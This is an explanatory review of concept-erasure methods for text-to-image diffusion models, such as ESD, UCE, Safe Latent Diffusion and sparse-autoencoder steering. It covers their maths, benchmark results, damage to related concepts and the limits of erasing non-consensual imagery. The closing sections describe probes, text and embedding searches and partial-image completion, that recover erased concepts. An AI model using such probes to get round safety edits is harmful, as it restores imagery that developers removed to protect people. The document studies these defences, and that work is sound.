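*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaces the training with one calculation. Its method, UCE, changes only two matrices in each cross-attention layer. The text encoder represents each piece of the prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding. One matrix turns this embedding into a key, and the other turns it into a value. UCE changes both matrices so that the embedding of the unwanted concept produces the key and value of something harmless.

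Write W_old for one of the original matrices and W for its replacement. The developer lists the concepts to erase, E, and the concepts to preserve, P, and looks for the W that minimises

Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

Here c_i and c_j are the embeddings of the erased and preserved concepts, and v_i is the old matrix's output for a substitute. The substitute might be "art" for an artist's name, and it is an empty prompt for nudity. The first sum is small when each erased concept gives the output of its substitute, and the second is small when each preserved concept gives the same output as before.

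This is a least-squares problem, the same kind that a statistician solves to fit a straight line through points. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero and collecting the terms that contain W gives the answer directly:

W = (Σ_E v_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) × (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, with (1, 0) for the concept to erase and (0, 1) for the one to preserve. Suppose also that the old matrix is the single row (3, 5), which gives 3 for the first concept and 5 for the second, and that the substitute's output is 1. The first bracket is then 1 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (1, 5). The second bracket is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it changes nothing, so the new matrix is (1, 5). It gives 1 for the erased concept and still gives 5 for the preserved one.

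Real embeddings overlap, which makes it harder to change one concept alone. Suppose a third concept, on neither list, has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The edit also lowers its output from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6. Adding related concepts to the preserved list limits this effect. UCE also includes a preservation term for every coordinate of the embedding, because the second bracket might otherwise have no inverse.

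The whole edit takes less than a minute. On the ten objects used to test ESD, the classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures after this edit, compared with 12.6% after ESD-u. Recognition of churches fell to 8.4%. The developer can also remove many concepts in one calculation. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased 100 artists with little loss of general picture quality, but quality collapsed when they erased 500.

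UCE did worse on nudity, cutting detections by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u in the same test. This is probably because UCE changes only how the model responds to words, and leaves unchanged the layers that can draw a body without any mention of nudity. ESD-x, which changes only the same layers as UCE, performed about as well.

Like fine-tuning, closed-form editing doesn't slow down generation. Both methods change the model's parameters, so a user cannot simply leave the change out. Some papers obscure this by calling UCE, a closed-form method, "training-free" and grouping it with steering methods, which users can remove.

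### Steering the model while it runs

Steering is older than either of the other two approaches. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third noise prediction to the usual two at every denoising step. It comes from a fixed text that lists twenty unwanted subjects, including violence, nudity and drug use. The method combines the three as follows:

prediction = unconditional + w × [(conditional − unconditional) − μ × (unsafe − unconditional)]

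The factor μ can differ for each number in the grid that represents the unfinished picture. It is zero wherever the conditional prediction exceeds the unsafe one by at least a set threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two, up to a maximum of 1. This is meant to correct only the parts of the picture that the prompt is leading towards an unwanted subject.

In the earlier example, the unconditional prediction is 0.2, the conditional prediction is 0.5 and the guidance scale is 7.5. If the unsafe prediction is 0.6 and μ has reached 1, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55, compared with 2.45 without the correction. If the unsafe prediction is only 0.3 and the threshold is small, μ is zero and the result stays at 2.45.

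Schramowski and colleagues usually left the first few steps uncorrected to preserve the overall composition. They offered four strengths of correction. For a prompt that led to nudity, the medium setting tended to produce a bikini, and stronger settings added more clothing.

The team made ten pictures for each of the 4,703 prompts later used to test ESD. Classifiers flagged 39% of the original model's pictures as inappropriate, and 9% of those made at the strongest setting. Many of that 9% may have been harmless, because the classifiers' false alarm rate was also about 9%.

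ESD uses almost the same subtraction as Safe Latent Diffusion but trains the model to produce the result by itself. Safe Latent Diffusion repeats the calculation for every picture, with three predictions per step instead of two, but an operator can change the list of suppressed subjects or the strength of the subtraction without retraining the model.

Later steering methods work inside the network, on the activations, which are the numbers that its layers pass to one another while making a picture. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, replace some of them. They first run the model on pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without, and record the activations in the feed-forward layers, which process each location of the picture separately. They then mark the activations that matter in the harmless run but matter even more in the run with the concept. When a user makes a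 picture, the program replaces the marked activations with averages from the harmless runs:

new = M × harmless average + (1 − M) × current

M is 1 for marked activations and 0 for the others. Suppose three current activations are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the harmless averages are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and only the first is marked. The next layer then receives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

On the 4,703 prompts, this reduced detections of exposed body parts from 665 to 6, while ESD left 123 and UCE left 182.

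A difficulty with changing activations is that one of them may respond to several unrelated subjects. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, dealt with this by means of a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features. It has to rebuild the original activations while using only a few features at a time, and as a result many features come to match something recognisable, such as a butterfly or a brick-like texture. To find the features that belong to a concept, the researchers gave each one a score:

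score = share of all feature activity in pictures with the concept − share in pictures without it

A feature that accounts for 6% of the activity in pictures of butterflies and 1% in other pictures scores 0.05. Most features score close to zero for any given concept, so the few that score high are easy to select. During generation, the autoencoder converts the activations into features, and the program multiplies the selected ones by a negative number. The autoencoder then converts the result back into activations for the next layer.

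Cywiński and Deja tested this on a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects. When they removed a style, a classifier failed to find it in 97% of the pictures that should have shown it. The classifiers still recognised other styles 99% of the time and objects 98% of the time. Objects were harder to remove. A classifier failed to find the removed object in 84% of the pictures that should have shown it, while other objects were still recognised 90% of the time and styles 77% of the time. A fine-tuning method called SalUn did better on all three of these object-removal measures.

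Multiplying a concept's features by a negative number can produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training, which may spoil the image. According to *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), a method called PER reduces this problem by replacing the affected patches instead. This requires locating the patches, and *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a simple rule for doing so, which is to mark every location where at least one of the concept's features is more active than its average.

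Steering adds computation to every picture. Cywiński and Deja measured a slowdown of about 10% for their method. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured 73% for the same method on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, and 14% and 126% for two other steering methods. They estimate that the three methods add roughly $110 to $960 per million pictures at typical prices for rented processors. The cost per picture is small, but a large service pays it continually, whereas it pays for an edit to the parameters only once.

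*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) describes steering as lightweight and reversible. Reversibility lets an operator correct a mistake or allow a concept in some settings. But users of an open-weight model can reverse the steering too, so the approach suits closed services better.

Xiahou and colleagues tried to combine the precision of sparse autoencoders with the permanence of fine-tuning. Their method first finds the cross-attention block whose features are most closely tied to the concept. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to calculate what that block would output without the concept, and trains the block to produce that output. The developer can then discard the autoencoder. Training uses only the block's recorded inputs and outputs, so it doesn't repeat the whole denoising process for each example. In one test it took about 11 minutes,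 roughly half as long as the same training starting from prompts.

### Newer kinds of model

ESD and UCE were designed for early versions of Stable Diffusion, which take tens of steps to make a picture. Xiahou and colleagues tested ESD on three models by measuring how often a classifier failed to find the erased concept, averaged over nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The rate was 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 42% on the larger SDXL. On SDXL-Turbo, which makes pictures in a single step, it was 17.2%, compared with 17.8% for the unmodified model, so ESD had no measurable effect. Xiahou and colleagues suggest that ESD depends on acting over many denoising steps, which SDXL-Turbo does not have. Their own method scored 80% on the same test, although it removed parachutes less than half the time.

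Other new models differ in what the network predicts and how it processes the prompt. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use rectified flow, a form of flow matching designed to follow a straight path from noise to picture. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found that ESD as published was incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. ESD's principle can still be adapted, because a flow-matching model also makes predictions with and without a prompt, and a developer can subtract one from the other. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead treats erasure in these models as maximising a reward.

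In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted the ESD target to FLUX and to a video model, storing the change as a LoRA. With early Stable Diffusion, researchers can compare the embeddings of single words to help decide which concepts to preserve. These comparisons are less reliable with FLUX because it also uses a text encoder called T5, whose embeddings depend more on the whole sentence. Fan and colleagues instead used a language model to choose the concepts to preserve.

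They also put a limit on the damage that each training update may do. Let g_e be the direction that improves erasure fastest and g_p the direction that best preserves everything else. The program follows g_e unless that would harm preservation by more than a tolerance ε. If it would, the program adds just enough of g_p to stay within the limit:

d = g_e + λ g_p, with λ = (−g_p · g_e − ε) / ‖g_p‖²

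Suppose the erasure direction is g_e = (1, 0), the preservation direction is g_p = (−1, 1) and the tolerance is ε = 0.2. Following g_e alone would set preservation back by 1, five times the tolerance. The formula gives λ = (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4, so the update is d = (0.6, 0.4). This sets preservation back by exactly 0.2 and makes 60% as much progress on erasure as g_e alone. With a tolerance of zero, training could stall whenever the two aims conflict directly.

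If an erasure LoRA remains a separate file, a user can leave it out as easily as any steering code. To make the erasure as hard to remove as ESD's, the developer has to merge the LoRA into the model's parameters before release.

Autoregressive models need a larger change because they don't remove noise. Infinity, one such model, starts with a very coarse version of the picture and adds detail at increasingly fine scales. At each scale it calculates probabilities for many possible pieces of the picture, called tokens, and chooses among them. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *SACE* that applying a diffusion-style erasure method at every scale ruined the pictures. Pushing the model away from a concept made its probabilities nearly equal, so it chose tokens almost at random and produced blur and broken shapes.

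The researchers argue that the prompt fixes the subject of the picture at the first scale and that later scales mostly fill in detail, so they confine erasure to the first scale. They penalize probabilities that are too even and add a second term that keeps the model's response to harmless prompts close to the original. Even two older methods, UCE and Forget-Me-Not, achieved some erasure once the researchers restricted them to the first scale. The argument depends on Infinity building a picture from coarse to fine, so it doesn't extend to autoregressive models that produce patches one at a time in reading order.

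### How researchers score erasure

Researchers have to measure both whether the concept is gone and whether the model still works. They usually combine several automatic scores.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Concept classifier | Counts how often a classifier no longer finds the concept in pictures that should show it | A picture can pass because it is too distorted to recognise |
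| Nudity detector | Counts exposed body parts, or pictures that contain them | Results depend on which body parts count |
| CLIP similarity | Uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to score how well a picture fits its prompt | A picture can fit the prompt and still look poor |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | Compares statistics of a large set of generated pictures with those of a reference set; lower is closer | It says little about any single picture |

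Many of these tests use Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from a public archive of what Stable Diffusion users had typed. Software for detecting abusive language flagged only 1.5% of them as toxic, so the set is a good test of whether a method can stop unwanted pictures without relying on explicit words in the prompt.

Even with the same prompts, results vary considerably from paper to paper. Three papers report how far ESD and UCE reduced detections of nudity on I2P:

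| Paper | Reduction with ESD | Reduction with UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues | 83% | Not tested |
| Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues | 64% | 49% |
| Sun and colleagues | 82% | 73% |

All three used the same detector, NudeNet, and the first two teams had three members in common. Part of the variation may come from which body parts they counted. Of the 665 body parts that Sun and colleagues detected in the original model's pictures, about 300 were armpits, bellies and feet. Excluding those would raise UCE's reduction from 73% to about 83%. ESD did better than UCE in both papers that tested the two, so comparisons within a paper are more trustworthy than percentages from different papers.

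A classifier's score also needs to be compared with the original model's score. In Xiahou and colleagues' one-step test, the classifier failed to detect Van Gogh's style in 58% of the pictures that the unmodified SDXL-Turbo made from prompts for it, so an erasure method that changed nothing would appear to have removed the style from more than half of them.

Distorted images can make erasure look more successful than it is. When SDXL-Turbo generated images in four steps, the erasure method ESD appeared to remove parachutes 83% of the time, but researchers who looked at the images found them dense, abstract and cartoonish.

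FID can reveal this kind of damage, but its meaning depends on the reference set. Some papers compare the erased model's output with real photographs, and others with the original model's output. When the original model is the reference, a very low FID may only mean that the method changed almost nothing. In the one-step test, ESD had the lowest FID of all the methods and the least effect.

Most of these scores are based on new pictures that the erased model makes from text prompts, so they don't cover edits to existing photographs. They also describe the model as its developer released it. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) proposes a further criterion, "erasure persistence", meaning that the concept stays suppressed after someone fine-tunes the model again.

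## What should be erased, and what else is lost with it?

Developers must first choose a target to erase, usually a word or short phrase. This is easy for a cartoon character, because the name picks out one recognisable figure. It is harder for sexual or violent content, which takes many forms that no single word covers. NCII is harder still, because it depends on whether the person shown consented, which the picture can't establish. Erasing any of these also tends to make the model worse at drawing other things.

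### Narrow and broad concepts

In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and Safe Latent Diffusion, to 33 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used a language model to write about 10,000 varied prompts for each concept and measured how many of the resulting pictures showed that concept.

| Type of concept | Before erasure | After erasure, best to worst method |
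|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 63% | 0.1% to 8.5% |
| Characters and other intellectual property | 68% | 2.6% to 34.9% |
| Artistic styles | 64% | 3.8% to 41.3% |
| Not safe for work (NSFW), including violence | 65% | 27.2% to 60.3% |

All seven methods removed most traces of celebrities, but none came close to that with NSFW content. UCE did best on celebrities and worst on NSFW content, which it barely reduced. The detectors may explain part of the gap. A face recogniser was used to detect each celebrity, whereas NSFW content was detected with a general classifier of inappropriate pictures, which may have flagged some pictures that no longer contained the target.

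Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that broad concepts are hard to erase because they vary so much. Violence includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, and they show examples in which two earlier methods removed the blood but left the gunfights and riots. Most methods push the model away from a concept in one direction, which works for a specific concept like Pikachu but not for one that takes many forms.

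Their own method uses several directions. For each broad concept they prepared 400 prompts, wrote a second version of each without the concept, and generated four pictures from each version. They used CLIP to turn the pictures into lists of numbers, subtracted the harmless versions from the others, and sorted the differences into 16 clusters. The centre of each cluster, which they call a prototype, stands for one form of the concept. They then converted the prototypes into a form that the model can use like a prompt. When a user's prompt is similar enough to one of the prototypes, the program steers away from the closest one:

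prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional) − β × (prototype − unconditional)

Here β sets the strength. In the earlier guidance example, the unconditional prediction was 0.2 and ordinary guidance gave 2.45. If the prediction for the prototype is 0.6 and β is 5, the result falls to 2.45 − 5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.45.

The researchers tested this on I2P, the set of 4,703 user prompts, and counted how many pictures a classifier flagged as inappropriate.

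| Category | Unmodified model | ESD | Prototype method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 54.5% | 16.4% | 1.7% |
| Violence | 40.1% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Shocking | 42.1% | 16.1% | 10.1% |
| Illegal activity | 19.4% | 16.7% | 5.5% |
| All seven categories | 35.6% | 12.2% | 5.2% |

ESD removed most of the sexual pictures but hardly reduced pictures of illegal activity. The prototype method worked more evenly across categories, though it still left one in ten of the shocking pictures. TRCE, a recent fine-tuning method, came close to it with 5.7% overall, so a method can do well without using many prototypes.

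These rates would probably be higher with more direct requests. Moon and colleagues found that the same classifier flagged 34% of the unmodified model's pictures from I2P prompts, but 65% of those from their own NSFW prompts. After erasure with ESD, the rates were 19% and 34%.

Breadth also matters for harmless objects. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) tested eleven methods on 18 concepts. Many of the methods failed on at least one of cat, dog and frog, but all removed golf balls, gas pumps and tench, a freshwater fish. Those three easy objects belong to the same set of ten as the churches and parachutes used to test ESD and UCE, so scores on that set may overstate how well erasure works.

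### Can a developer erase non-consensual images?

The line that Qiwei and colleagues draw between consensual and non-consensual pictures leads to an argument against relying on erasure to prevent NCII:

1. An intimate picture of a real adult is NCII because that person did not consent to it.
2. The picture does not show whether the person consented.
3. Erasure changes what a model can draw, so its target has to be something visible.
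4. A developer therefore has to erase a visible substitute, usually nudity. This removes some acceptable pictures and misses some abusive ones.

Consent can make a sexual picture of an adult acceptable, but sexual pictures of children are illegal whatever anyone agreed to, so a developer who blocks them does not lose any legitimate consensual pictures. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) also requires an identifiable person, which suggests erasing identities instead of nudity. That could protect celebrities, whom most methods remove well, but it would do little for private people, because their likeness comes from an uploaded photograph.

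The circumstances of a request often give strong evidence about consent, which the picture itself does not show. If someone uploads a classmate's photograph and asks a service to undress her, she has almost certainly not agreed. A closed service could also require proof of consent before making an intimate picture. Both kinds of evidence come from the request or the user's account, and the service can act on them with a check outside the model.

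Erasure in the weights cannot depend on evidence of consent, because the model responds to the same input in the same way for everyone. An operator could switch steering off for users who have proved consent, but only this rule about users would separate consensual from non-consensual pictures, since the steering would still suppress nudity in general.

The argument therefore holds for adults, and in practice erasing nudity affects life drawing, medical illustration and classical sculpture. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), an automatic judge classed a picture of a white marble-like statue as violating the nudity policy. A researcher who relies on such a judge would count the loss of statues as a success.

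Erasing nudity leaves many abusive edits possible. Qiwei and colleagues cite pictures altered to remove women's hijabs, which may show no nudity. A model with nudity erased could still draw women in bikinis, as Grok did, and Safe Latent Diffusion at medium strength tends to produce such pictures from prompts for nudity. A woman whose colleague made such a picture from her photograph would have good reason to object to it too.

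A provider can accept all this and still erase nudity. A company that makes pictures for advertising loses little by refusing every nude, and an artist who wants one can use another tool. Qiwei and colleagues argue similarly that, in moderation, wrongly restricting a consensual picture is often reversible, while failing to stop sexual abuse does irreversible harm. This is a good reason to tolerate some lost art. The argument does not extend to hijabs and bikinis, because a ban wide enough to cover them would also remove swimwear catalogues and ordinary portraits. It also assumes that a model can lose nudity without losing much else.

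### Why other concepts suffer

In the earlier two-number example of closed-form editing, the edit changed the matrix from (3, 5) to (1, 5). This reduced the output for the erased concept, (1, 0), from 3 to 1 and left the output for the preserved concept, (0, 1), at 5. It also reduced the output for an unlisted concept that overlapped with the erased one.

The size of that loss follows a simple rule when the preserved concepts do not overlap with the erased one and the erased concept's embedding has length one:

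change to another concept = overlap with the erased concept × change to the erased concept

The overlap is the dot product of the two embeddings. A closely related concept with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.8 with the erased concept, so its output falls by 0.8 times the intended drop of 2, or 1.6, from 5.4 to 3.8.

Adding the relative to the preserved list protects it better, but when concepts overlap, better protection for one makes the results worse for the others. Solving the equation again gives the matrix (1.64, 5.48). The relative's output now falls by only 0.8, to 4.6. But the erased concept gives 1.64 instead of 1, so about a third of the intended change has not happened. The concept already on the preserved list also drifts, from 5 to 5.48.

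In a real model, it is harder to predict which other concepts erasure will damage. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) used three erasure methods to make 900 altered copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each copy had one person, dog breed or type of scene erased, and they checked the effect on the other 99 concepts in the same group. None of the four measures of concept similarity they tested reliably predicted the damage.

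Similarity did matter in some cases. When a method called SPARE erased a type of scene, the most similar scene was among the five worst affected in 56 cases out of 100, compared with about five expected by chance. With another method, MUNBa, the result was barely better than chance. A mistake with random seeds made the measurements for people and scenes noisier, which could hide a real connection. But similarity was a poorer guide for dog breeds than for scenes, even though the researchers had corrected the mistake for dog breeds. Developers can use similarity to find some of the concepts at risk, but they would need to test many others too.

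According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), even erasure guided by reference images instead of words may suppress unrelated things that have the same shape or pose as the target.

### What the benchmarks found

Papers on erasure often report that it preserves the model's general quality. Fuchi and Takagi found the same for ten of their eleven methods when they used captions of everyday photographs as prompts. Few such captions relate to the erased concept, so they are a poor test of collateral damage.

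In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) looked instead at concepts closely related to the erased one. For example, they erased "cat" and then asked for tigers and cheetahs. They also tried synonyms such as "kitten" and "tabby", which should disappear along with the target. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised what the prompt asked for, averaged over ten erased objects, or over 15 erased artists in the last column. Receler, MACE and AdvUnlearn are newer methods that involve training.

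| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% |

UCE did little harm to similar objects, but it often left the target and its synonyms in place. Receler removed the target most thoroughly, but the model also lost two-thirds of its ability to imitate similar artists. Erasing Degas changed the style of images in the manner of Mary Cassatt, and erasing koalas damaged images of tree kangaroos. Erasing one subtype could also badly damage others. In tests such as erasing goldfish and then asking for guppies or koi, recognition fell from 92% to 37% with Receler.

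Even when the pictures showed the right subject, they were often worse, with misaligned limbs or a lack of sharpness. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that should have survived erasure. In each pair, one picture came from the original model and the other from the model after erasure with UCE. They tended to prefer the original model's pictures for quality and saw fewer distortions in them.

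Erasing a concept can also damage related concepts, and the relation is not always obvious to a person. Moon and colleagues used CLIP to pick the 100 dictionary words closest to each erased concept, and generated ten pictures for each word. Several methods for erasing Pikachu, a yellow cartoon creature with long ears, also made the model worse at drawing bananas. The unmodified model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten pictures, compared with six after erasure with UCE, two with ESD and one with Receler. Lemons fell from nine to three with ESD and one with Receler, and Mickey Mouse fell from nine to three with ESD and zero with Receler. The model still drew some bananas after erasure with MACE, but a sample picture had the wrong colour, so removing Pikachu may also have weakened the model's ability to produce yellow.

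Ten pictures per word are too few to compare methods on bananas alone, but the pattern holds over the whole benchmark. Averaged over the four types of concept, recognition of the nearby words fell from 59% to 54% with UCE, 32% with Receler and 26% with ESD. When NSFW concepts were erased, recognition of nearby words fell from 61% to 12% with ESD. It fell only to 57% with UCE, but UCE had removed hardly any NSFW content, so less damage to other concepts would be expected.

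Erasure can also miss words that lead to the target indirectly. Fuchi and Takagi used a method called SPM to erase Van Gogh's style, but when they asked for a painting of a starry night, the picture was still in his style. *The Starry Night* is one of his best-known paintings, so a developer could add the phrase to the list of targets, but this might spoil the model's pictures of ordinary night skies.

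To measure such leaks, Fuchi and Takagi wrote prompts that suggested a concept without naming it. A picture scored zero if it still showed the concept, and otherwise up to 1, depending on how closely it resembled the original model's picture. Average scores for artistic styles ranged from 0.18 to 0.42, excluding SDD, a method that badly damaged the whole model. The same methods all scored above 0.9 on a related test with prompts that named the style. Celebrities were harder to bring back indirectly, with scores from 0.52 to 0.75, perhaps because fewer other words point to a particular face.

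Newer tests check for other kinds of damage. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) found that measuring only how well the target disappears can miss serious failures in how the model combines several things in one picture. *eval-unlearn* (2026) runs different kinds of erasure method on the same base model and scores them on nine measures, including how well other concepts survive. Results on its public leaderboard could be easier to compare than percentages from separate papers.

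### Protecting neighbouring concepts

The simplest way to protect other concepts is to give the erasure method a list of them to preserve. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other relatives to this list one by one, pictures of the relatives improved but did not fully recover. Cats also gradually reappeared, much as the erased concept did in the two-number example. Erasing the target's synonyms along with it worked better, and distorted related pictures less than erasing the target alone.

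Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, use a stricter rule for closed-form editing. They allow only changes that have no effect on the keys and values of the preserved concepts:

Δ · c = 0 for every preserved concept c

where Δ is the change to the matrix. In the two-number example, the change was (−2, 0), and its effect on the preserved concept (0, 1) is −2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so the rule allows it. If the developer also preserves (0.8, 0.6), the only change that satisfies both conditions is (0, 0), and nothing can be erased. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room, but every independent concept on the preserved list takes some of it.

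The researchers erased 1,000 concepts and then generated pictures from ordinary captions. FID, where lower is better, was 14 for the original model, 47 after erasure with their method and 69 after erasure with UCE. Their method did less damage than UCE, but a threefold rise in FID does not support their description of the pictures as indistinguishable from the original model's.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to separate what is special about a target from what it shares with its relatives. Their method steers the model while it runs, by changing the values that cross-attention takes from the prompt. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes everything that points in the target's direction t. The new method first calculates a different direction:

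d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

B contains the values of M concepts to keep, I is the identity matrix, and γ controls how strongly the method protects those concepts. Suppose Snoopy's value is (1, 1), where the first number stands for Snoopy's own features and the second for a general cartoon look. If the one concept to keep has the value (0, 1) and γ is 0.5, the new direction is (2, 0.67), which points mainly at Snoopy's own features. At full strength, removing the old direction changes the kept concept from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5), while removing the new one changes it only to (−0.3, 0.9).

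In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Snoopy as the only target, this removed Snoopy slightly better than AdaVD and preserved other characters better. It did less well with two targets, Snoopy and Mickey Mouse. The CLIP score for Mickey fell from 26.6 to 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD. A lower score means more thorough erasure, so more of Mickey probably remained than with AdaVD.

Another approach, used by a method called GLoCE, is to change only the part of the picture where the target appears. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) found that this was not enough to protect closely related flowers and dog breeds. Its method adds a step that searches a large list, such as the titles of Wikipedia articles, for concepts related to the target and strengthens them while weakening the target.

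They erased two flowers and two breeds, one at a time. With their method, a classifier still recognised 76% to 84% of the related flowers or breeds, and it recognised the target in at most 16% of pictures. GLoCE preserved nearly as many of the related flowers or breeds, 74% to 79%, but the target was still recognised in 28% to 92% of pictures. In the worst case, ESD and MACE preserved only 42% to 43% of the related flowers or breeds. The new method is a clear improvement, but it still lost between a sixth and a quarter of them.

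Nudity is especially difficult to erase because it is so closely related to the human body. *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (2026) describes how an aggressive method for video models can remove nudity by removing the person. This looks like a complete success on a measure that counts only exposed bodies. Even the gentler method that the paper proposes kept the person in only 78.5% of cases.

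## Does an erased model still know the concept?

Researchers usually test erasure by prompting the model for the concept in words and checking the picture. If a prompt for a dog produces a garden without a dog, the method passes. But Lu, Kriplani and colleagues point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) that a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture from a meaningless string of letters. So a picture without a dog may mean only that the word "dog" no longer produces dogs, while the model can still generate them.

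### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure might work. In avoidance, the method redirects the prompt but leaves the model able to draw the concept. In destruction, it makes the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. ESD and UCE change how the model responds to the concept's name, so they look like avoidance. Gradient ascent looks more like destruction. It reverses ordinary training, adjusting the parameters to make the model worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept.

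If an erased model merely avoids a concept, some other input, such as an odd prompt or a half-finished picture, should bring it back. No input should do so if the model has lost the ability to draw the concept. That loss should also do more harm to other concepts, because it changes what the model can draw and not just how it reads a prompt.

A model that has lost the concept should substitute the nearest thing it can still draw, while a model that avoids the concept should produce more varied substitutes. The researchers found roughly this pattern when they increased the strength of erasure step by step. Gradient ascent tended to produce one substitute for each concept, and ESD's substitutes varied more. They treat this as weak evidence because avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, as with UCE, where the developer chooses it.

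### What the probes brought back

The main evidence comes from probes, which are tests that try to bring the erased concept out of the model. Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with seven methods. Besides UCE, two versions of ESD and gradient ascent, they tested three methods designed to be harder to defeat:

- Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original's parameters in the opposite direction.
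- RECE repeats a closed-form edit like UCE's on inputs that still produce the concept.
- STEREO searches for such inputs too, and then fine-tunes the model against them.

Two of the probes search for an input that makes the erased model draw the concept. One searches for text and the other for an embedding, so the second can find inputs that no one could type. In a third probe, the original model begins a picture of the concept and the erased model finishes it. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, how often it recognised unrelated concepts that should have survived.

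| Method | Ordinary prompt | Text search | Embedding search | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
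| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The seven methods look almost equally good with ordinary prompts, but the embedding search shows large differences between them. It brought recognition under UCE back to 71.2%, close to the unmodified model's 78% on the same concepts, so UCE had removed very little.

The methods that resisted the probes best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the model could draw unrelated concepts only about half the time, compared with three-quarters of the time after UCE. This general damage cannot fully explain why the methods resisted the probes. If gradient ascent had made the model a third worse at every subject, the embedding search should still have recovered the erased concept in about half of the pictures, but it did so in only 0.6%.

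The trade-off is also fairly loose. ESD-u was much harder to probe than UCE, and scored less than five points lower on unrelated concepts.

### Why one probe is not enough

A failed probe doesn't show that the concept is gone, because another probe may still recover it. With RECE, the text search recovers the concept in only 7.2% of pictures, but the embedding search recovers it in 58.2%. STEREO resists both searches, which resemble the inputs it was trained against, but it fails more often when given a partly denoised picture from the original model. When the original model had done the first 5 of the 50 denoising steps, the model erased with STEREO finished the picture as the concept 3.2% of the time. After 10 steps, this rose to 21.2%.

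Another probe adds random noise during generation and keeps the best of several pictures. On average it recovered less than the embedding search, but in some cases it brought back a church from models treated with gradient ascent or STEREO after both searches had failed.

Probes can also overstate what an erased model still knows by supplying part of the concept themselves. When Lu and colleagues masked part of a picture and had the erased models fill it in, the classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of results for every method, including gradient ascent. But the classifier was applied to the whole picture, most of which had not been masked. Having an erased model finish a picture started by the original model raises the same problem, because the unfinished picture already contains some of the concept.

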